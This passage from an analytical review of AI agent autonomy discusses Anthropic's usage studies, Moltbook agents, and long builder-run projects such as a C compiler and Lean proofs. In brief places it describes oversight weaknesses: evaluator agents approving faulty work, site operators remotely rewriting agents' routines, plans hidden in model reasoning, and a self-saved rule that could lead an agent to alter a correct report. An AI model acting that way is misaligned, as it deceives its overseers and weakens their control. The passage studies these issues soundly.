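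The number of actions also rises with the user's expertise, which makes it harder to treat as a measure of autonomy. A novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about 12, though much of that gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, among other things, Anthropic found 9 per cent more actions for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, which compounds to about 41 per cent from bottom to top. Precise instructions were one of the signs of expertise, so a longer chain of actions can result from a better brief, whereas in Falcone and Castelfranchi's account an agent gains autonomy as its client specifies less.

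The classifier's reliability is uncertain. Anthropic compared some of its labels with automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but doesn't test whether the classifier attributed decisions to the right party. Anthropic also says that many sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably, so there is no firm standard for checking the classifier.

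The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which a script or another program starts Claude and no user converses with it. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity. Claude may well make more of the decisions in these runs because nobody is there to make them once the work has begun, but whoever wrote the script could have settled most of the plan beforehand. The 70 per cent figure covers only interactive users, who are the people most likely to make decisions.

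### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the earlier of the two studies, timed each turn from when Claude started working to when it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

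The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that people were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time Claude spent, and Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable. A model that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would be consistent with both figures and have no unused capacity.

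Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. It asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action be approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

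That is plausible, though the figures don't show individuals changing their habits. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone in that group who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The experienced users are therefore also unusually heavy users, and may have differed from the rest at the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked.

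Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
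| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only one in twenty user interruptions was to change the goal. Most of the others that Anthropic could categorise were about how the work was going, which fits the finding that users decide the goal and leave the method to Claude. Claude's own stops to ask questions are weaker evidence about its judgement, because Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous and accepts that it may not be asking at the right moments.

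### What the clock leaves out

Running time is a poor measure of autonomy because it depends on several things unrelated to who decides. If the shop's report script takes twenty minutes to run, an agent that starts it and waits has a long turn without choosing anything. A faster model doing the same work has a shorter turn. An agent that divides the till logs among four subagents finishes sooner than one that reads them in sequence, although it has organised more of the work itself. The million-move Towers of Hanoi run was very long, but the researchers had fixed the whole strategy in advance.

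More recent figures have the same problem, but they give some idea of how use is changing. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from open-source developers, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code was 55 minutes. That is longer than Anthropic's figure, though the developers are a different and probably more skilled group. Users pushed back after roughly 46 per cent of prompts, and they waited for the agent to finish and then wrote a correction more often than they interrupted it. A measure that counts only interruptions therefore leaves out much of the control people exercise.

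*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's Codex up to June 2026. Each week, more than 10 per cent of users had at least three agents running at once at some point. The share of individual users who made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person over eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The heaviest users among OpenAI's own staff hand out, monitor and review several streams of work at once, so they have little chance of following each agent step by step. OpenAI's employees have unlimited use of the product and help to build it, so Johnston and colleagues present them as a possible preview of other workplaces rather than as typical users.

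To study the many agents that run outside these coding products, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million individual tool requests from its customers' software for autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. About 73 per cent of the requests appeared to have a person involved in some way, though this is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible.

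Routine checks on whether a system was working, which a timer started at regular intervals, were among the groups of actions with the highest autonomy scores, at 8.0. They scored high because nobody was supervising them. The score measures the absence of people at the moment of action, so it would be the same whether the agent had chosen its job or was following a checklist.

### A timer and a folder of files

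Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days the agents were debating their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. To many observers, the agents seemed to be pursuing their own interests.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that stays active on the owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how these agents came to visit Moltbook. A timer called the heartbeat starts the agent every 30 minutes by default and has it work through a list of recurring jobs. An owner who wants the agent on Moltbook installs a set of instructions from the site, which tell the agent to add a job to its list. If 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, this job has the agent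 download the current routine from Moltbook's server and follow it. The people who run Moltbook can therefore change what the agents do on their next visit without the owners doing anything.

In outline:

```
every 30 minutes:
    load the owner's files: persona, working rules, memory
    download Moltbook's current routine
    call the model repeatedly to carry out the routine
    save the time of this visit
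```

The rest comes from the owner's files, including SOUL.md, which sets the persona, and AGENTS.md, which contains working rules. Owners can write their own or keep the defaults. The default persona begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and encourages the agent to have opinions and to disagree. Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. A model that receives both texts and posts about its own identity is more or less following its instructions, much as Szeider's agents explored because their system prompt required it.

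*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, describes how people could also post on Moltbook without an agent, by passing the site's test for agents and using its programming interface. It documents bursts of spam that reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. Readers therefore can't tell from a post whether it came from an agent running on its timer, an agent whose owner had just told it what to write, or a person using a script.

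### Detecting people by irregular posting

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these cases by timing. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while an owner who prompts it by hand will do so at odd moments. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 counted as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. In the invented examples below, the agents check Moltbook about every four hours, the minimum interval in the instructions Li describes.

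| Account | Hours between posts | Average | Standard deviation | CoV | Label under Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that posts at every check | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.18 | Autonomous |
| Agent prompted by its owner at odd times | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| Agent that posts at one check in ten, at random | Varies | 40 | 37.9 | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| Agent that posts at every check, on a laptop closed for one weekend | Nine intervals of 4, one of 60 | 9.6 | 16.8 | 1.75 | Human-influenced |

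Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. Li also traced six stories that had attracted worldwide attention to the first account to post about each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Li concluded that the talk of consciousness, the religion and the hostility to humanity were probably human performances carried out through agents.

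The first two rows of the table show why the idea is attractive, and the last two show where it goes wrong. Regular posting is good evidence of a timer, but irregular posting is poor evidence of a person. *Autoreflection* (2026) makes this objection and lists other causes: an agent may react to a mention, wait because the site has limited its posting rate, run out of paid usage, or simply not post when it wakes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a striking case of the problem. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, yet typical gaps between their actions were under four minutes and often under one. One account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. No person was typing those. (They counted comments as well as posts, and Li counted only posts, so the two measures aren't identical.)

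Choosing whether to post has an odd effect on the coefficient. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfect schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The number of checks from one post to the next then has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

CoV = √(1 − *p*)

This is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75, so an agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. An agent that reads the site and usually finds nothing worth adding is classified as ambiguous, although it is making more of a choice.

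Li used an outage as the main check on the method. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when the site returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li took this as confirmation that human-operated accounts had come back first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts this explanation by attributing a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart to agents on timers resuming before people did.

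The outage can also make a regular agent look irregular. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, and Li describes removing only intervals shorter than a second. An agent that posted every four hours from the site's launch to the end of the study, except while the site was down, would have about 64 intervals of four hours and one of 68, which gives a coefficient of about 1.6. Li's method would label it human-influenced, even though a timer triggered every post. Accounts that posted both before the outage and soon after it are the most likely to be mislabelled this way, so the check may partly have measured the outage.

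Other reasons to doubt the result are that Li did not know how any of the accounts were actually operated, and that 82 per cent of them had too few posts to classify. Promotional wording and the type of account that owned the agent, which might also have revealed human involvement, were not significantly related to timing. The result also depended heavily on the period. In short windows, the share of autonomous accounts was 9.2 per cent before the outage, 47.9 per cent just after it and 39.3 per cent later.

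Li's evidence from tracing viral stories is weaker still. To trace talk of consciousness, Li searched for words such as "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post consistent with careful human composition, but language models also readily write posts like it. Li also treated a sharp fall in a topic after the restart as a sign that people had been sustaining it. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, fell almost fourfold, more than talk of consciousness did, so a fall of that size can evidently happen without people having been behind the posts.

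None of this supports the original headlines. According to Li, security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled some 1.5 million registered agents, and that anyone with access to the exposed database could post as any of them. This is reason enough not to treat a startling post as an agent's own idea. The evidence is much weaker for the estimate that more than half of the accounts were under human influence. Even a perfect method of this kind would show only whether a person or a timer had started the agent, not who had written its persona and routine.

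### Changing the instructions and watching the agents

Observing how agents respond when their instructions change is a better way to find out what drives them. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes over 40 days, and compared these with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. New posting limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, as expected of rules the site can enforce. General advice, such as to upvote good posts or stay on topic, had little effect until the site's operators made it an explicit step in the agents' routine. After they redesigned the routine on 1 March, daily posts halved.

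Agents wrote millions of comments, but 97.3 per cent received no upvotes, probably because commenting was part of the regular routine from early on and upvoting wasn't. The researchers couldn't control what else changed on the site at the same time, so no single before-and-after comparison is conclusive. But more than nine in ten authors never returned to comment under their own posts, and agents with a strong interest in a discussion might be expected to go back and read the replies.

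Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, went further and ran thirteen agents of their own on Moltbook for a week. They therefore knew every prompt. A timer started each agent every 20 minutes, and all thirteen followed the same seven steps:

1. Check notifications and reply to comments on the agent's own posts.
2. Read the 25 newest posts and find three of interest.
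3. Comment on them, solving the site's verification puzzle each time.
4. Upvote anything interesting.
5. Follow agents whose posts it has upvoted several times.
6. Write a post, if inspired.
7. Record the time of the visit.

The routine prescribes each habit that someone would see from the results alone: the agent reads widely, answers its critics, makes friends and sometimes has something to say. For example, the routine required the model to find three interesting posts but let it choose which ones.

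One agent kept all the default settings apart from this routine. For the others, the researchers changed one thing at a time: the persona file, the model or the working rules. Personas made the biggest difference to how much the agents wrote.

| What varied | Shortest average post or comment | Longest average post or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (four agents) | 9 words | 261 words |
| Model (four agents) | 96 words | 216 words |
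| Working rules and memory (four agents) | 66 words | 93 words |
| Nothing (the default agent) | 92 words | 92 words |

The personas make this result less surprising. Oracle, the nine-word agent, was told that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, while Explainer, the 261-word agent, was told to unpack every idea fully. The experiment mostly confirms that models follow such instructions for a week in a noisy public setting. Training also affected the agents' behaviour. Oracle never asked a question because its persona forbade it, but the agent running on GPT 5.4 never asked one either, though its persona had no such rule.

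The working rules for two agents granted them full autonomy to post, join communities and act on their own judgement, while the rules for two others required them to be cautious and hold back when in doubt. The agents with full autonomy took part in eight and five communities, and the cautious ones in four and eleven, so the cautious pair took part in slightly more on average. With one agent per condition, this could easily be chance, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that the agent with eleven communities explored so much because it kept no memory and so formed no habits. Writing "full autonomy" into a prompt didn't visibly produce more independent behaviour.

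The agents also did not run entirely by themselves. When a session hit a technical limit, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes changing how often the agent ran. Someone using Li's method might have taken those irregularities as signs that people were choosing the posts.

### Owners who keep their agents interesting

Over a longer period, the agents tended to repeat themselves. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 agents that posted regularly between January and June 2026. They converted each post or comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the average distance between pairs of texts that an agent wrote in the same week. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. In the groups they followed for eight weeks, the average distance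 was 0.79 between posts by the same Reddit user and 0.49 between posts by the same agent. An agent's average distance fell by about 0.013 a week during its first four weeks, while Reddit users showed no such decline.

The pattern resembles the behaviour of the small agent that wrote its own tasks and kept returning to the same programming exercises. But about one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth both for variety in its own output and for difference from other agents. To find out why, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53.

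About 94 per cent of the surveyed owners had changed their agent's setup, and roughly two-thirds did so at least weekly. Owners of more varied agents stepped in about as often as the rest, but they changed different things. Among owners who had made changes, 39 per cent of those with more varied agents had most recently altered the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6 per cent of those with less varied ones. In the interviews, one owner said he had noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff" and had widened its subject from food prices to finance. Another described giving his agent a library card, by which he meant talking with it at length about books that had influenced him.

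An agent that seems to develop surprising new interests may have got them from its owner. One owner, though, hoped that his agent would "take on a life of its own", and another said that themes had emerged that he had never mentioned to it. These agents may have produced ideas their owners didn't foresee, but a model can combine familiar material in unexpected ways without having any interest in the result.

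The evidence for the owners' influence is suggestive at best. Lai and colleagues selected interviewees by how novel their agents were and didn't assign anyone a way of working, so varied agents might have led their owners to experiment more. All eleven interviewees were men, most with jobs in technology. The survey covered only agents that were more distinctive than average, and fewer than one in five invited owners gave a usable answer. The researchers also couldn't tell whether owners had drafted or edited any of the posts.

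The interviewers asked owners to put a few questions to their agents and send back the unedited replies. One agent, which promoted its owner's professional platform, described the arrangement in terms close to a definition of executive autonomy: "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." The reply is weak evidence by itself, because the owner's setup shaped it just as it shaped the agent's posts. But it is consistent with the owner's statement that he didn't much care what the agent said as long as it earned upvotes and nobody flagged it as spam.

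## Case reports from people who build agents

Oota and colleagues stopped their experimental agents after 24 actions. The main evidence about very long runs comes from builders' published accounts of agents that worked towards one goal for hours, days or weeks. These accounts also describe how the builders set up the work, which usage statistics mostly leave out.

| Project | Who set the goal | Who split it up | Who judged the result | How long it ran |
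|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker and music app | An Anthropic engineer, in a sentence | A planner agent; for the game maker, also the agents that built and tested it | A testing agent, then the engineer | About 4 hours for the music app |
| C compiler | An Anthropic researcher | Sixteen agents, mostly guided by failing tests | Test suites, an existing compiler and the researcher | Two weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Anthropic staff, in one line | The human proof for the main route, agents for the rest | Proof-checking software | 11 days |
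| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | Anthropic staff | Staff for 59 milestones, agents for the rest | Proof-checking software | 28.7 hours |
| Classification of finite simple groups | The company Axiom Math | A blueprint of 108 milestones, then agents | Proof-checking software | 24 days |

A person set the goal in every case. It is harder to tell where the sub-goals came from, because builders also divide up the work through tests, starting material and instructions to a planner.

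### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a scaffold that Anthropic uses to turn a request of one to four sentences into a working application. One request was for a retro game maker with a level editor and a playable test mode. The planner expanded this into 16 features across ten stages of work, called "sprints". A generator agent wrote the code, and an evaluator agent clicked through the running application as a user would.

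Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. The third sprint alone had 27 criteria. If the work scored below a fixed threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the generator had to try again. The models therefore wrote most of the sub-goals and many of the checks, but passing every check did not guarantee a good game maker.

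The evaluator's prompt was based on Rajasekaran's own standards. In early runs, the evaluator often found real faults but approved the work anyway. Rajasekaran searched the logs for verdicts to disagree with and rewrote the prompt, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable.

The plan went well beyond the request, adding music, sound effects and an AI assistant for designing levels. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features, but a user who hadn't seen those instructions could easily take the additions for initiative.

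A single agent given the same request produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's version was playable, though a wall blocked the way through the level. It also cost more than 20 times as much, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the roles and how much came from doing more work.

Rajasekaran removed parts of the scaffold as newer models came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so an earlier scaffold cleared the context and handed notes to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so Rajasekaran dropped the context resets. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the build, but kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and built fewer features.

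The simpler scaffold built a music production application for $124. The generator worked for over two hours without sprints, but the evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's February 2026 project, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, ran sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same code without a planner or lead agent. Carlini specified a compiler written from scratch that could compile Linux, and settled a few points of its design. He prompted each agent to break the problem into small pieces, choose what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. An agent claimed a task by writing a file with the task's name in a shared folder.

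In most cases, the agents picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. The tests strongly influenced which problem that was. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and their feedback, because agents with a faulty checker would solve the wrong problem. A suite of several hundred independent tests also gave the agents several hundred sub-goals, so each agent could work on a different failing test.

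Compiling Linux, however, was one large task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini's solution was a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the result worked, the fault lay outside the agents' share. If it failed, the test could switch some of that share to GCC and try again. With one bad file among 1,024, halving the suspects each time would find it in ten rounds. (Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and needed a further search.)

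The agents could now fix different bugs in different files. Anyone reading a log of their work would see them dividing up the job among themselves, but Carlini, who wrote no sub-goals, had made this possible by changing the test.

Over two weeks, the agents used nearly 2,000 sessions at a total cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. They kept working because a script started a new session whenever one ended. One agent ended its loop by accidentally killing the program that ran it.

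The result was a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed it for Modular and called it a "competent textbook implementation". Carlini wanted the compiler to have no dependencies, but it calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. A test that only checks whether Linux starts would miss this. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other limitations but only partly succeeded, and new features often broke old ones.

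### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional direction from one researcher, Tianyi Peng.

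*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's timeline of the run, reports that the agents followed Wiles's argument as set out by the mathematicians Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, so they didn't have to find the main route themselves. They took the opening of the argument from a plan by a project at Imperial College London, and adapted 106 files from that project and one other. Staff wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, usually checked that they were true before working on them, and proved them. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems.

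Some of this work was clearly planning. On the third day, an agent dropped its intended route to a result after another agent pointed out a mistake. On the fourth, an agent found that a lemma a colleague had expected to take a few days depended on a theorem expected to take months. The agents were worse at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

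The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. It stores a graph linking each statement to the smaller ones it depends on, much like the graph of sub-goals in Li and colleagues' design. Agents can split a statement further and look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Peng also sent short messages about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

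*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, Peng and three colleagues, November 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers, running an early version of a newer model, coordinated through an ordinary database. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

Even without the platform, the agents worked from a decomposition made by people. They received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The prompt included instructions for the lead to divide the work and for the helpers to expect assignments. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, about one every hour and a half, each with encouragement to continue.

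The second run is good evidence that a newer model can organise a thousand agents with general-purpose tools, but much weaker evidence about whether the model could have chosen the milestones. It also can't show what made the work faster, because the model, the number of agents and the starting material all changed together. Elapsed time also exaggerates the difference, since a thousand agents running for 28.7 hours use 28,700 agent-hours, while 50 agents running for 11 days would use 13,200.

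In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude had worked "largely autonomously" in the first run, stressing how little people had contributed. In November, comparing that run with one that nobody steered, Martin said the same work had relied on a researcher's direction. Both descriptions fit a run in which one person occasionally set priorities. They illustrate Castelfranchi's point that anyone who calls an agent autonomous has to specify from whom and about what.

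### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version of the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Groups are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from the finite simple ones. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. For the Lean version, Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code.

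Accounts differ on who divided up the work. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, credits Axiom's system with splitting the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. But the project's own website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, calls the 108-milestone plan "the initial blueprint we gave the agents". The blueprint follows the original human proof and draws on 139 papers and books. That phrase doesn't show whether people wrote the blueprint or software drafted it from those sources. The site names 31 human contributors.

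Axiom had to revise the plan as well as translate it, because it found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. The most serious was a gap in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Closing it required a different route and a new theorem, so people and agents revised this part of the plan together. According to 虎嗅网, the specialists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon helped to close the gap, using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

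Anyone can run the Lean check, so readers don't have to take the company's word for the result. But the check can't establish whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by a term. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the one-line statement matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires many more definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families.

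Lean also doesn't check whether the code is useful to others. Anthropic acknowledges that the first Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) treat a correct proof as only part of the goal. They support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

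### How much of the plan was human

The three mathematical runs divide the planning roughly as follows:

| Run | From existing human mathematics | From staff | From agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first | The main route, an opening plan and 106 adapted files | The target statement, the platform and occasional priorities | The intermediate statements and their proofs |
| Fermat, second | The same classical route | The list of 60 statements, the roles and a choice of 47 lemmas | Further splitting, assignments and proofs |
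| Classification | The original proof | The blueprint and continuing direction | Most of the detailed statements and proofs |

Agents produced nearly all the sub-goals by number. The classification contains 2.05 million declarations, which include definitions as well as theorems, or about 19,000 for each milestone in the blueprint.

This count understates the human contribution because, under Korf's search formula, the first sub-goals reduce the search most. In the earlier twelve-step example, a single sub-goal halfway along reduces the search from 531,441 states to 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458, or by 99.7 per cent. Two more evenly spaced sub-goals reduce it to 108, removing only 1,350 more states. Real proofs are much less regular, but the first few well-chosen milestones can still reduce the search more than thousands of later ones. In these projects, mathematicians had found most of those first milestones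 over several decades.

The agents still had a great deal of executive autonomy within the route. Human proofs skip steps that Lean requires, and people had expected formalising Fermat's Last Theorem to take years.

### Successes that the builders chose to publish

If ten teams each try a project with a one-in-five chance of success, at least one will succeed 89 per cent of the time. A successful team's report will look much the same whether the other nine failed or never tried. Anthropic does disclose some failures, including the early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem. It also reports that more than half of its runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. But nobody outside the company knows how many other projects it tried and abandoned.

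The builders also chose tasks that suit agents because the results are easy to check. Compilers have large test suites, and Lean can check a proof without human judgement, while the shop owner's till total is a much weaker check.

None of these reports includes a proper comparison group. Rajasekaran's single agent had a much smaller budget, and each of the mathematical projects changed several things at once or had no comparison. The controlled comparisons of agent teams matched budgets but used much shorter tasks.

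Finally, the companies that wrote the reports benefit from impressive results. Anthropic sells the models and a service for running agents, and Axiom builds AI for mathematics. Outsiders can inspect the compiler and check the proofs, so this matters less for the finished work than for accounts of who did what. In the Fermat timeline, for example, Claude chose most of the published excerpts of its own reasoning, and Anthropic didn't independently verify the mathematical claims in them.

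### Parts of a scaffold that go stale

Rajasekaran concludes from removing resets and sprints that every part of a scaffold "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". These assumptions can go out of date when a better model arrives. Anthropic repeated the claim in April 2026 in two more articles, *Agent Harness Design* and *Scaling Managed Agents*. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the context resets were "dead weight" once Opus 4.5 no longer needed them.

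Whether a part has gone stale depends on the benefit it brings to a given model *m*:

benefit(*m*) = result of *m* with the part − result of *m* without it

A part of the scaffold has gone stale if it helped the old model but makes almost no difference to the new one, or makes it worse. Testing this takes four sets of runs, because each model has to be run with and without the part. Suppose an old model succeeds 40 per cent of the time without a planner and 60 per cent with one, and a new model succeeds 80 per cent of the time without one. The planner might still help the new model, for example by raising its success rate to 90 per cent.

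The evidence for the resets is fairly good, because Anthropic ran the same scaffold with both models and saw that the second no longer wrapped up early. The evidence for the sprints is weaker, because the two published examples differ in both the model and the application, although Rajasekaran did remove parts of the scaffold one at a time and review the effect. An earlier attempt to simplify the scaffold drastically did not match the original's results.

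Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) extends the argument to planners and subagents. Anthropic staff compared designs at several large customers and found that a single agent that loads instructions as it needs them frequently produced better work than a team of subagents, often faster and at lower cost. Anthropic therefore recommends moving many planners, routers (calls that decide which subagent handles a request) and specialist subagents into the main loop. It still recommends subagents for parallel work, for tasks that would overfill one context window, and for cases where a single agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools.

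These results may have causes other than stale assumptions. Anthropic also observes that companies often give each department its own subagent, copying the organisation chart. Such a design may have been poor from the start, in which case removing it would have helped with older models too. Differences between the tasks may explain why the recommendation seems to conflict with Rajasekaran's decision to keep a planner. Answering a customer's question about an order takes less planning than building a complete music application from a one-sentence request.

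*Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, describes a scaffold that lets the agent create, change and delete its own prompts, skills, memory and subagents while it works. Prime Intellect released it in August 2026. They argue that parts fixed in advance can't adapt to what an agent learns during a run. The model gets one environment for running Python code instead of a set of separate tools, and starts subagents by calling a function there. With Claude Opus 5, the scaffold scored 95.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive games, above the reported baseline for human experts. That score alone doesn't show how much the self-editing contributed, since a strong model might also do well in a fixed scaffold.

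Not every component of a scaffold reflects a weakness of the model. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer and may wait weeks for a delivery. If its computer crashes while it waits, software has to restore the record of completed steps so that the agent doesn't order the same parts again. A more capable model would need that record just as much.

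Other assumptions become less safe as models improve. One is that an agent can't do much harm with a password that has limited permissions. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic considers giving an agent such a password, but instead keeps passwords entirely out of the environment where the agent's code runs. Better models may therefore need less help with planning but stricter limits on what they can reach.

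### When planning moves into the model

If the shop's operator removes the planner and lets the model organise the work in its main loop, the model chooses whether to make a plan, how detailed to make it and when to revise it. This gives it more executive autonomy from the scaffold's designer. The owner's position hardly changes, because she still sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent.

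The model's planning habits come from training, which now shapes choices that the scaffold's designer used to make. The agent therefore depends less on that designer and more on the company that trained the model. Operators can't edit a trained habit the way they can edit a planner's prompt, which takes a minute. Karten and colleagues expect their scaffold to work better as companies train new models around it.

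The plan may also become harder to see when the model plans within its reasoning. A separate planner produces a list that the software can store, show to the owner and hold until she approves it. Without that planner, there may be no such list. The operator can still require approval before the agent changes the report script, but that controls only that change, not the rest of the plan. Researchers also learn less from the scaffold's code about where the sub-goals came from, so they would have to compare different models in the same scaffold, as Gui did with coding agents.

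None of this gives the agent motivational autonomy, because a sub-goal serves the owner's request whether a separate planner writes it or the model forms it while working.

Some scaffolds let the agent rewrite its own standing instructions, as the optional memory feature in Deep Agents does. While fixing October's report, the shop agent might save the instruction "always make the report's total match the tills". If the tills were faulty in November, that instruction could lead it to change a correct report. An instrumental goal would then have persisted after it stopped being useful, although the owner never asked for it and no training put it there. The operator could remove the goal by deleting a line from a file, but that might not remove it from a model later trained on records of such runs.

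## Philosophical arguments about whether scaffolded agents are autonomous

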